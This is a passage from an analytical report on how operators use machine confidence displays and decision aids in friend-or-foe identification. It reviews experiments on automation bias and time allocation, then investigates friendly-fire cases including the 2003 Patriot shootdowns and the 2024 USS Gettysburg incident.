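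Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) then compared displays that showed the aid's reliability as a pie chart or a mesh pattern, either inside the identification symbol or beside it. Participants told friend from foe better with the mesh, which degraded as reliability fell. They also relied on the aid more appropriately when the symbol and its reliability were shown as one object. That agrees with the Australian review's finding about added text.

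Operators also have their own estimate of the base rate of hostile contacts, and a briefing can shift it. In another experiment in Bryant's report, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village, and the researchers warned them of a general threat before some groups of encounters but not others. The warning led the reservists to report more contacts as hostile, including slightly more friends and civilians, but did not make them significantly better at detecting real hostiles.

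### Confidence that changes with the case

The best evidence for showing operators a machine's confidence comes from aviation. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006), 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the network's overall reliability. The other half saw continual updates of its confidence and had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice.

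The pilots with updated confidence also estimated the network's accuracy more precisely and were more willing to reverse their first response when it didn't work. Reversing matters with ice because wing and tail stalls require nearly opposite recoveries. A pilot can feel within seconds that a recovery is failing, but a ship's crew can't take back a missile fired at an airliner. The experiment is therefore strongest as evidence for showing confidence where an operator can act, watch the result and try a different response.

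The form of the advice also matters. *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* reports an experiment in which 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the problem, and nine had a command display that showed what to do. Accurate information from either display helped. Pilots given inaccurate information did worse than those with no aid, especially with the command display. By analogy, a message that describes conflicting evidence is safer than "engage", because the operator still has to judge whether the evidence justifies the action.

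### Which probability to show

"The system is 90% reliable" can mean at least three things: that 90% of all its answers are right, that 90% of its alerts are real, or that it detects 90% of real threats. Du and colleagues tested which of these measures helps people most.

Sixty students each did 100 ten-second trials of a simulated drone mission. They had to keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while looking for a person in four photographs. The circle and the photographs were on separate displays, and students could see only one at a time. A detector called out "Danger" when it found a person, and students could trust it or switch displays to check. A person was present in 30% of trials. Each student worked with a weaker and a stronger detector and saw one kind of probability throughout.

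| Probability shown | Its value (weaker / stronger detector) | Silences left unchecked | Total score out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all answers that are right | 74% / 90% | 47% / 80% | 10.6 / 12.2 |
| Share of alerts that are real, and of silences that are safe | 54% and 92% / 78% and 97% | 84% / 91% | 11.0 / 12.2 |
| Share of threats detected, and of safe scenes left silent | 87% and 69% / 93% and 89% | 38% / 60% | 9.9 / 11.4 |

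The students who saw the detection rates scored worst. To use those rates, they needed to combine them with the base rate by Bayes' rule, but Du and colleagues had not given the students the base rate. The other two groups did not differ significantly from each other in total score. All three groups found threats about equally well, so the difference in total score came from the joystick task. Students who trusted the detector when it gave no alarm had more time for that task.

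Du and colleagues assume that if 97% of silences are safe, an operator should leave about 97% of them unchecked. That is doubtful, because the operator can't tell which 3% are misses. If all silences look alike, the best policy is to check either all of them or none, depending on how much time a check takes and how much harm a miss would do. A crew facing incoming missiles might rightly check a silence that a student should ignore.

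However, the chance that an alert is real changes with the base rate. For the stronger detector, it would fall from 78% to about 8% if threats appeared in 1% of cases instead of 30%, so somebody has to keep the displayed figure current.

### Threat labels in a soldier's view

*Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) reports a test of labels on 36 active-duty American soldiers, 29 of whom were included in the analysis. In virtual reality, a figure walked towards each soldier from 50 or 75 metres away, wearing camouflage that mixed friendly and enemy patterns in varying proportions. The soldier had to judge whether the figure was a friend or an enemy while watching nearby windows for civilians.

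In the first condition, each target had only a box around it. The second added a bar above the box that filled up as the estimated chance that the target was an enemy rose, and the third used a row of ten dots in the same way. The estimate changed ten times a second and became more accurate as the target approached. The researchers expected both the bar and the dots to improve participants' accuracy, and the dots to work best, because people tend to understand "8 out of 10" better than "80%".

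The display made little difference to errors overall. But when soldiers called a distant target in unblended camouflage an enemy, they were wrong 18% of the time with the plain box, 39% with the bar and 33% with the dots. For near targets, the figures were 10%, 10% and 5%. Gardony and colleagues conclude that soldiers are normally cautious about calling someone an enemy, and that the labels removed this caution when the target was hard to see.

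That conclusion is tentative because the analysis compared enemy calls with friendly calls under each display and did not directly test one display against another. The estimates are also imprecise, with ranges of 6% to 34% for the plain box and 20% to 47% for the dots. The printed range for the bar, 1% to 22%, is probably a misprint because it does not contain the bar's own estimate of 39%.

The experiment also used game elements, such as a running score, that encouraged haste and helped cut the average response time from 15.7 seconds in the team's previous study to 3.3 seconds. Soldiers who answered that fast saw the label when it was least accurate. A designer could withhold the label until the estimate has settled, but the warning would then come later.

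### Better-calibrated trust without better decisions

A display can make people trust correct answers more without improving their decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each of 40 questions, workers made a prediction, then chose between it and an AI model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated and shown as a frequency, such as "correct 8 times out of 10" on similar people.

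Workers who saw the model's confidence chose its answer more often when that confidence was above 80%, while those who didn't see it chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. The display calibrated workers' trust by the usual standard, but their final answers were no more accurate.

The workers were right 65% of the time on their own and the model 75%, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. A low confidence figure let the workers see that the model might be wrong, but their own answers were even less likely to be right. They mostly agreed with the model already when its confidence was high.

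Zhang and colleagues also gave some workers an advantage over the model by telling only the workers a person's marital status. This made no significant difference to how often they chose the model. But it was a weak test, because the model's accuracy fell only from 84% to 83% without that fact. An air-defence operator with a flight plan that the machine lacks has a much bigger advantage. Charts explaining how each attribute contributed to the model's answer did not help either, though only nine people saw them.

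### Confidence that spreads from machine to person

Showing the machine's confidence can also change how sure people are of themselves. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 online participants did an income task in three rounds of 40 questions, first alone, then with an AI, then alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, with an average confidence of 80.4%. Participants' average confidence in their own answers moved closer to the AI's in the second round and stayed closer in the third.

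The shifts were modest, about 0.4 of a standard deviation with the AI and 0.3 afterwards. They occurred even though participants gave their own answer and confidence before seeing the AI's on every question. The AI's role, whether it advised, had an equal say or made the decision itself, made no significant difference. Immediate feedback on who was right weakened the effect, and the confidence of participants who received it was not significantly closer to the AI's in the last round than in the first.

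Every participant saw the AI's confidence, so the study had no comparison group to show what practice alone would have done. But the change in confidence appeared when the AI was introduced, and participants' accuracy stayed at about 64%. At that accuracy, someone whose confidence rises to 80% becomes overconfident by 16 points, although someone who starts at 95% becomes better calibrated as their confidence falls.

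This is a problem for any design that gives the decision to the operator or the machine, whichever is more confident. If the operator partly copies the machine's confidence, comparing their confidence levels reveals less about which is likely to be right. Air-defence crews also rarely get the feedback that weakened the drift, because they may not learn what a track was for hours, if at all.

People will change their minds even in response to random advice. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants in two experiments identified targets as enemies or civilian allies, then heard a robot agree or disagree at random. Their accuracy fell by about 20%. This is an example of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants were more willing to reverse a judgement that someone was an enemy than a judgement that someone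 was a civilian, so bad advice to hold fire may be more persuasive than bad advice to shoot. They also changed their minds more readily when their first answer was wrong, which limited the loss of accuracy.

### Why the results conflict

Du and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement between studies to the kind of probability each one showed. Their explanation fits an experiment by Bagheri and Jamieson (2004), who told people how often an automatic monitor caught faults and found no benefit. It doesn't fit the results of Fletcher and colleagues (2017), who put rings on simulated sonar returns to show the chance that a target was present. Du and colleagues recommend showing that kind of figure, but it didn't make people better at telling targets from noise. Gardony's soldiers and Zhang's online workers also saw the recommended kind.

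A better predictor is whether the operator could do something useful with the uncertainty. The pilots could try another recovery and see whether it worked. Du's students could look at the photographs and spend the time they saved on another task. The online workers had no better source than the model. The soldiers could have waited for the target to come closer, but the game encouraged them to answer early.

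The Australian review supports this account, finding that displays of uncertainty improved decisions in relatively easy tasks but not in harder ones. In hard cases, the person and the machine often have the same poor information. This is a problem for confidence-gated speed, because the machine defers mostly hard cases. A deferral message probably helps most when it directs the operator to evidence that the machine did not use.

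Earlier reviews estimated that an aid starts to help rather than hinder at about 70% reliability. *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task* (Monfort, 2017) found no single threshold for identifying vehicles on a battlefield. The threshold depended on the target's range, whether the aid tended to miss vehicles or raise false alarms, and whether soldiers had to find a vehicle or name its type. These factors strongly affected performance but had less effect on how much people trusted the aid, so operators may not notice when the aid begins to hurt their performance.

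Studies also measure different things. Du's displays changed what people did without changing how much they trusted the detector, so measuring only trust could have made the displays look like a failure. Zhang's displays changed whose answer people chose, but people were right just as often as before, so measuring only reliance would have made those displays look like a success. A navy choosing a display should therefore measure false engagements and missed threats, not trust.

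### From students to military operators

Some of these findings probably apply to military crews. Bayes' rule is hard for anyone to apply mentally, so a display that makes the operator do it will probably fail on a warship too. The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. The students in Du's study saw a threat in three trials out of ten and lost only a few points for a mistake. Some checked the photographs more than they should have because they found the joystick task boring.

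Experience also changes the results. The Australian review reports that uncertainty significantly slowed inexperienced users but did not affect experienced users' decision times. Tests on students may therefore overstate how much an uncertainty display slows a trained crew. Gardony and colleagues attribute their soldiers' reluctance to call someone an enemy to training against friendly fire, which students would not have had. But no civilians did the same task, so the experiment can't confirm this explanation.

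*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does compare the two populations on one task. According to Defense One (2026), its participants were 236 West Point cadets and 702 demographically similar members of the public. Each classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile by the shape of the wings and tail, with 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and some features hidden. They then received right or wrong advice, given with high or low confidence by an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. This design can separate deference to a machine from deference to any confident adviser, which the experiments with only an AI can't do. However, cadets are students, and few have operated a weapons console.

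Researchers have studied more senior officers mainly through surveys. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) examines what shapes trust in AI for strategic decisions among officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. Such surveys measure attitudes, and Monfort's results suggest that attitudes are a poor guide to performance.

Laboratory sessions also tend to leave out fatigue. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition*, a study of undersea threat detection, automatic cues pointing to possible targets did not improve performance at times of day when people were alert. Performance with the cues did not decline with fatigue, but tired participants became more confident in their false alarms. A system that acts on operators' reported confidence would therefore need testing on crews at the end of a night watch.

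## Giving people more time when the machine is unsure

Operators can't use a warning about uncertainty if they have no time to act on it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tested giving people more time on cases where the machine is unsure and less on the rest. They wanted to counter anchoring, people's tendency to stay too close to the first answer they see, in this case the machine's.

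They model anchoring as a distortion of Bayes' rule, in which a person raises the likelihood ratio of the machine's answer to a power β greater than 1:

odds = prior odds × evidence ratio × (machine ratio)^β

Suppose an operator's own evidence favours "friendly" by 6 to 1, the machine's answer favours "hostile" by 3 to 1, and the prior odds are even. With β = 1, the operator correctly concludes "friendly" at 2 to 1. With β = 2, the operator treats the machine's 3 to 1 as 9 to 1 and concludes "hostile" at 3 to 2.

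### More time to spot planted errors

In the first experiment, 47 online workers predicted whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. They practised on 15 cases and were told that the machine was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 cases with its prediction on the screen, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case, and could not move on early. In eight cases, the researchers had reversed a correct prediction.

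Participants rejected 48% of these planted errors when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. In the other cases, they disagreed with the machine about 10% of the time, however long they had. Extra time therefore seems to have helped people use what they knew without making them more likely to disagree in general. The estimated effect is about 1 percentage point per second, but its size is uncertain, with a 95% range of 0.1 to 1.8.

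### The rule for dividing the time

For a question with two possible answers, the accuracy of a person working with a machine is:

accuracy = P(agree | machine right) · P(machine right) + P(disagree | machine wrong) · P(machine wrong)

Suppose extra time raises disagreement with wrong answers from 48% to 67%, as in the experiment, but also lowers agreement with right answers from 95% to 90%. If the machine is right 60% of the time, joint accuracy rises from 76% to 81%. If it is right 90% of the time, joint accuracy falls from 90% to 88%. With these figures, extra time improves joint accuracy only when the machine's chance of being right is below about 79%.

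Nobody knows in advance which answers are right, so Rastogi and colleagues sort cases by the machine's confidence. They assume that extra time never lowers joint accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. The best policy then gives each high-confidence case the minimum time, t_min, and divides the rest equally among the low-confidence cases:

t_low = (T/N − t_min · P(high)) / P(low)

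Here T is the total time, N is the number of cases, and P(high) and P(low) are the shares of cases in each group. If the average is 17.5 seconds per case, the minimum is 10 seconds, and the two groups are the same size, each low-confidence case gets 25 seconds.

The assumption about high-confidence cases is hard to accept for a weapon, because it means that human scrutiny can never improve a confident answer. A classifier can be very confident and wrong about unfamiliar input, and a person with a few more seconds might notice the mistake. Rastogi and colleagues recommend a minimum time above zero for this reason. The policy could still be right under the weaker assumption that each extra second improves accuracy more on unsure cases than on confident ones, but designers would have to measure whether that is true.

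### Testing the policy

The second experiment used the same task with 479 people. The machine received only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information it lacked. Each person judged 40 cases, half with machine confidence of at least 75%. One group worked without the machine, and the other four groups saw its predictions under different time rules.

| Group | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy where the machine was wrong and unsure |
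|---|---|---|
| No machine, 25 s per case | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Machine, 17.5 s per case | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Machine, 10 or 25 s at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Machine, 10 s if confident and 25 s if unsure | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with "high" or "low" confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The machine alone was right 60% of the time. Giving people more time when the machine was unsure did not significantly improve overall accuracy compared with giving them equal or random amounts of time, and it did no better than people working alone. It helped only when participants also saw the machine's confidence, and only in cases where the machine was wrong and unsure. Those cases were about a quarter of the total, so a six-point gain on them could raise overall accuracy by only about 1.6 points.

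Extra time without the confidence label added about one point on those cases. The results likely differ from the first experiment's because the planted errors contradicted facts participants could see, while many of the machine's natural errors were probably harder to spot.

The extra time and the label together did not fully make up for the harm of seeing a wrong answer. People who had 25 seconds and no machine did better on these cases, getting 61.8% right. But hiding the machine's answers would also have hidden its correct ones, and the groups with and without the machine scored the same overall.

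The policy also seems to have made participants distrust the machine. Those whose time depended on the machine's confidence, but who saw no label, agreed with 84% of its confident predictions, compared with 88% in the equal-time and random-time groups. They had only 10 seconds for these cases, which should have made them agree more. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the machine looked worse than it was because participants spent long periods only on its weakest answers. Showing the label reduced the effect.

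The experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of the label because no group got the label with equal time. The six-point gain may have come from the label alone or from the two together. If the label alone produced it, a ship could get the same benefit without taking extra time. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) provides weak evidence that the label alone didn't produce the gain. One of its designs displayed the machine's confidence whenever the machine was uncertain, and people did not perform significantly better than with an explanation alone.

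### Working against the clock

Time pressure often makes people rely more on a machine, though results vary. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) had 316 people solve logic puzzles, most of them with advice that was fully correct 60% of the time. When the advice appeared with the puzzle, countdown timers raised acceptance of faulty advice from 41% to 59%. When people had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, acceptance rose from 36% to 44%. Under time pressure, answering first took 55 seconds per puzzle, compared with 41 when the advice appeared with the puzzle, and accuracy was similar.

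Their earlier experiment, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without the timers. After working with the timers, people kept up the fast pace when the timers were removed. If a system hurries operators through easy tracks, they may not slow down for a doubtful one.

Time pressure can make even experts rely more on a machine's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology staff, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI. A 10-second countdown raised reliance on the AI's advice from 0.48 to 0.54, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it fully. Wrong advice overturned a correct judgement in about 7% of cases with or without the countdown. The average error in those cases was 28 percentage points with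 the countdown and 19 without it, but there were only 19 cases in each condition and the difference could be chance.

*Effects of Time Pressure*, a study of missile strike planning, found that people under time pressure used the automation more often but did not significantly change how they approached the problem. Swaroop and colleagues describe a contrary result by Cao and colleagues, who found that giving people less time to revise their first answer usually made them rely less on the AI.

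A simple explanation for much of this is that people short of time keep whichever answer they had first. Much of it also fits the conclusion of *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, based on luggage-screening experiments, that an aid can offset the harm of time pressure only if its advice comes after the person's own assessment. The small rise in reliance among Swaroop's participants who answered first fits less well.

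The best time to show people the machine's recommendation may change when they have minutes instead of seconds to decide. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, gave 393 people a set of conflicting documents and asked them to write a reasoned decision. People who had a language model from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone when they had 10 minutes, but worse ones when they had 30. A headquarters might therefore want its analysts to form a view before seeing the machine's recommendation when they have half an hour, but not when they have ten minutes.

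### Deliberately slow machines

A system can also give people time to think by delaying its answer. Park, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*, varied an algorithm's response time in simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm responded more slowly, people followed good algorithms more and bad ones somewhat less. In interviews, they often said they used the wait to think about the task and compare their own reasoning with the algorithm's.

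Maastricht University's *A system’s response time and its psychological consequences* reports nine studies, with 1,928 participants, in which people judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be worse than its quick ones and were less willing to rely on them. They did not judge slow human predictions this way. One explanation, reviewed in *Worth the Wait?* (2026), is that people think prediction is easy for an algorithm, so they give it no credit for taking longer.

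People can also mistake a delay for a fault. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026), people often took a language model's modest pauses as a sign of deliberation, but after a 20-second delay one participant wondered whether the internet connection had failed.

Confidence-gated systems pause longest when the evidence is weak, so an operator who mistakes the pause for careful thought by the machine would trust it most on its worst cases. Operators would do better to be suspicious, as the Maastricht participants were, but the system should state why it is pausing so that they don't have to guess.

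### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are prompts that interrupt quick acceptance of a recommendation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) says they originated in fields such as medicine and aviation, and gives checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" as examples. The most effective ones also tend to be the most frustrating to use.

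*To Trust or to Think* tested three forcing functions on people choosing which ingredient of a meal to replace to reduce its carbohydrates. Some participants had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion, some had to answer before seeing it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it. The simulated AI was right 75% of the time. When it was wrong, people picked the right ingredient 8% of the time with ordinary advice, 27% with a forcing function and 49% with no AI. The forcing functions reduced the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%.

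Overall accuracy was 57% with forcing functions and 56% with ordinary advice. The three forcing functions did not differ significantly from each other, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer requiring an answer over simply making people wait.

In *Who Thinks First?*, Su, Rimell and colleagues (2026) separated waiting from thinking more directly, using an essay-writing task with 398 people. One group could have an AI write text for them only after their own draft contained a position and a supporting argument. Another group got the same access after a matched delay, whatever they had written. Of the 60 people in the delay group who received access before finishing, 38 had not yet written both a position and a supporting argument, including 16 who had written nothing.

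Everyone then checked AI-written passages for errors without help. The group that had to write first finished faster than the delay group and spotted errors about as accurately. The comparison is imperfect because Su and colleagues recruited the delay group separately, and a timer fault denied access to 14 of its 94 members. Still, the empty drafts show that people can easily wait out a delay without working on the problem.

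Operators are especially likely to leave extra time unused when the machine agrees with them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that when the AI agreed with people's first decision, they spent only 54% as long on their second as when it disagreed. This saves time if both are right, but a shared error gets little scrutiny. Even when people do spend longer on advice, they do not necessarily rely on it more appropriately, as *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) found.

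*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) proposes a lighter intervention called selective friction, which shows a yellow flag beside a prediction only when the model is uncertain. It assumes that the uncertainty estimates are well calibrated and that users have been trained on what the flag means.

### Lethal stakes, short budgets and tired crews

Much of this is too slow for a ship under missile attack. If the crew wants time for two shots at the Mach 2 missile, spending 25 seconds on one doubtful track would use up all the time for the first. Answering first took 14 extra seconds in Swaroop's experiment, which is a third of the time available for a single shot. The allocation rule also assumes that time saved on one case can go to another, but each track has its own deadline. Dismissing an airliner quickly frees the operator but does not extend the deadline for the missile.

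A headquarters reviewing fixed targets can shift review time from some targets to others. Suppose one team reviews 1,000 targets at Operation Epic Fury's pace of 86 seconds each, and the machine is confident about 800. If those get 45 seconds each, the other 200 can get about 250 seconds each. But if the machine is well calibrated and 95% confident in each of the 800, about 40 of them would be errors, and each error would get only 45 seconds of review.

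Rastogi's rule also counts every error equally, which suits student grades but not weapons. Suppose a false engagement is four times as bad as a missed threat. If a track is 90% likely to be hostile, firing has an expected loss of 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. If another is 75% likely to be friendly, dismissing it has an expected loss of 0.25 × 1 = 0.25. The machine is more confident about the first track, but acting on that judgment has a higher expected loss. A military version should give time to the cases where further checking would prevent the most harm, which are not always the ones the machine is least confident about.

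Participants in these experiments risked little more than a small bonus, and higher stakes may not make people more careful with a machine's advice. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice lowered accuracy by about 18 percentage points, raised confidence, and made people less willing to withhold judgement. Adding stakes reduced the rise in confidence by just under a quarter but did not significantly change the loss of accuracy. This matters because a system whose fallback is to hold fire needs operators who are willing to say that they don't know.

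Fatigue is a further problem that these experiments did not test. In *To Trust or to Think*, forcing functions significantly improved performance when the machine was wrong only among people who enjoy effortful thinking, and a tired operator may not want to make that effort. In the undersea detection study described earlier, tired people also became more confident in their false alarms, so they may see no reason to use the extra time. A navy could test for this by recording what operators do with the added seconds at the start and end of a night watch, including whether they consult another sensor or wait for the timer to run out.

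## Misidentified aircraft and wrongly chosen targets in combat

Investigations of friendly fire reconstruct what the equipment displayed and what the crew believed. They therefore give some evidence of what a crew does when it believes a missile is seconds away, which experiments can't show when participants risk only a small bonus. They also allow a rough judgement of whether a confidence gate would have prevented the loss. That depends largely on whether the machine had recorded uncertainty about the target, or anyone using it had doubts, before the weapon fired.

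### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main defence against aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode an operator has to authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units in that campaign, nine against ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft. The Army's figure for fratricide, meaning attacks on one's own side, is therefore 18%.

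Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns at the request of the general in charge of Patriot training. The system had misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes on a radar's transmissions, and the crew had less than 10 seconds to decide. Earlier tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks, but developers did not fully fix the problem, and neither operator training nor the units' procedures mentioned it. Crews had instead learned to trust the system "without question".

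The same error rate causes more fratricides when more friendly aircraft are flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, compared the nine missile engagements with about 41,000 sorties by coalition aircraft. Two false engagements in 41,000 sorties is a rate of about 1 in 20,000, or about one-twentieth of the 0.1% limit in the earlier example of Wald's test. At 0.1%, the batteries would have shot down 41 friendly aircraft, and 82% of their engagements would have been fratricides. Sorties are a rough count of the chances for error, since some aircraft never came near a battery and others passed several.

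The Defense Science Board concluded that Patriot's operating philosophy, displays and software were a poor match for these conditions. The protocol was largely automatic and crews learned to trust the software, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not airspace crowded with friendly jets. Two checks that might have caught a mistake were also weak. The IFF mode then in use performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and poor data links could leave a battery with little information beyond its own radar.

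A gate that used only the classifier's score would have saved the Tornado only if that score was low. A better gate would have combined the score with the base rate and IFF's poor record, and so required much stronger evidence before firing. Ten seconds is enough for an automatic comparison with another radar, if the data links work, but hardly enough for a person to think the case through. The battery may also have had the less drastic option of switching off its radar. This removes the signal an anti-radiation missile follows, but leaves the battery unable to detect anything else.

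### A pause that ended in a launch

After the Tornado loss, commanders improvised a safeguard, which Hawley describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017). Units kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. When the system reported a ballistic missile, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and its interceptor destroyed the F/A-18.

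There was no ballistic missile. Hawley's later account attributes the track to electromagnetic interference with the radar. On this account, the interceptor switched on its own seeker as it neared the supposed missile and detected the jet instead. The Defense Science Board and Hawley's earlier report give a simpler explanation, that the system classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. The difference matters for the design of a gate because better identification could have saved the aircraft if the system had misclassified it. If the track was false, the system never assessed the aircraft's identity, and only a sensor free of the interference could have exposed the mistake.

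The standby order did create a pause, but the gate failed when the pause ended, because the action that ended it also fired the interceptor. The director either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A safer design would let the launchers return to ready while still withholding permission to fire, and would tell the person giving the order what it will trigger. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director, arguing that there was enough evidence to abort the interceptor in flight. Hawley thinks the board judged in hindsight, because the crews had done what their training and commanders had taught them.

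### What the Army changed

As a first remedy after the second shootdown, the Air Force, which controls Patriot units in the field, prohibited crews from firing without its specific authorisation, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for crews to request authorisation, so in practice the rule made holding fire the fallback for every class of target. Patriot fired no more shots in the campaign and, luckily, had no more missiles to stop. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in place.

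The Defense Science Board wanted more operator control, repairs to the IFF system and safe corridors for returning aircraft. The Army rewrote much of the software and tested a coordination centre at battalion headquarters, so that two people in a van would no longer decide alone. In the trial, fratricides and the conditions that lead to them, such as dropped or wrongly matched tracks, remained too frequent. Army evaluators concluded that existing training could not adequately prepare operators for the new software.

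By 2017 trainees were learning to question the system's classifications, and the Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, which Hawley thinks may be the most important change. But courses had not become much longer, and crews still moved to other jobs before they were proficient. Tests that departed from the script still produced errors like those of 2003. Hawley objects to an all-or-nothing automatic mode that gives operators few points at which to influence a decision, though not to automatic fire against a mass missile attack, which could overwhelm human operators. A confidence gate would add such points, but an inexperienced crew with 10 seconds to decide might simply approve whatever the machine recommended.

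### USS *Gettysburg*, December 2024

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired two missiles at Navy F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet after its two crew members ejected, and the second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind another jet. The ship targeted a third jet but did not fire at it, according to Marine Corps Times' account of the Navy's investigation. Yemen's Houthi movement had been attacking the ships with drones and cruise missiles that night.

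Unlike Patriot's, the cruiser's display indicated uncertainty by labelling the jets "unknown", but the crew came to treat them as Houthi cruise missiles. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a new shift had taken over in the ship's combat centre and did not know that IFF was malfunctioning. The investigation found "multiple data points" that should have shown the jets were friendly.

The equipment had been failing for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigators on an IFF system that sometimes displayed outdated returns and failed to match its replies with data from the wider sensor network. Link 16, the data link that ships and aircraft use to share positions, was also unreliable and went down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser had reduced its main radar's coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored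 it only shortly before the engagements. An early-warning aircraft overhead also had radar trouble, and observers aboard the cruiser believed that every friendly aircraft had already landed.

An invented example shows how the two false beliefs, about IFF and about the jets, reinforce each other. Suppose that a working IFF makes silence 20 times likelier from a hostile track than from a friendly one, and that silence means nothing if IFF is down. Suppose also that, before any IFF evidence, the odds that an approaching track is hostile are 1 to 2 while jets are still landing, but seem to be 20 to 1 to a crew that thinks they are all aboard. Bayes' rule gives these probabilities that a silent track is hostile:

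| What the crew believes | IFF is working | IFF is down |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly jets are still landing | 91% | 33% |
| Friendly jets have all landed | 99.8% | 95% |

A fault notice makes a large difference only if the crew knows jets are still in the air. A crew that mistakenly thinks the jets have landed will still see almost anything left in the sky as hostile. Correcting that mistake takes a different check, such as asking the carrier how many aircraft are still out.

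A gate that handed cases labeled "unknown" to a person would have achieved little, since a person made the decision. Investigators found that the commanding officer had low situational awareness, that the watch team could not help restore it, and that the decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. The Navy relieved the officer the following month. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* adds that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for missing warning signs or not voicing concerns, and for relying too heavily on the ship's technology.

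A gate linked to sensor condition would have had a better chance. It could have withdrawn permission to fire at unknown tracks near the carrier's landing path while IFF was faulty, until the carrier confirmed that no jets were there. The risk is that a real cruise missile might come from the same direction. By the earlier calculation, a Mach 0.9 missile reaches a ship within 104 seconds of crossing the horizon, which leaves time for a radio call but not a long discussion. The answer would also have to be reliable, and that night the carrier and the cruiser were giving aircrews conflicting information.

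The strike group was also slow to recognise the mistake. At 11:25 p.m. Greenwich time, its lawyer noticed friendly tracks where the ship had reported a cruise missile, and then a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The crew could have fired more missiles during that delay, but it could not have reconsidered the two launches, because both missiles had left the ship by 11:26. A confidence gate does nothing about this kind of delay unless evidence of an error, such as a friendly aircraft reporting that it is under fire, automatically suspends permission for the next shot.

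Some of the causes lay outside the combat system. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) cites a lack of joint training, poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning crew members who challenge a doubtful decision. The cruiser had operated with the carrier's group on only 7 of the previous 45 days. The Navy has since started 15 training initiatives and spent more than $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis, the combat system used on the cruiser and many other warships. TWZ quotes a Navy official who said the IFF fault affected ships "across the board", and a second ship with the same fault would have been a poor source of confirmation.

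### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Less is known about two later incidents. Three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, the third day of Operation Epic Fury. US Central Command's statement, *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), says that Kuwaiti air defences shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* includes losses reported as late as September but gives no cause for these three beyond friendly fire.

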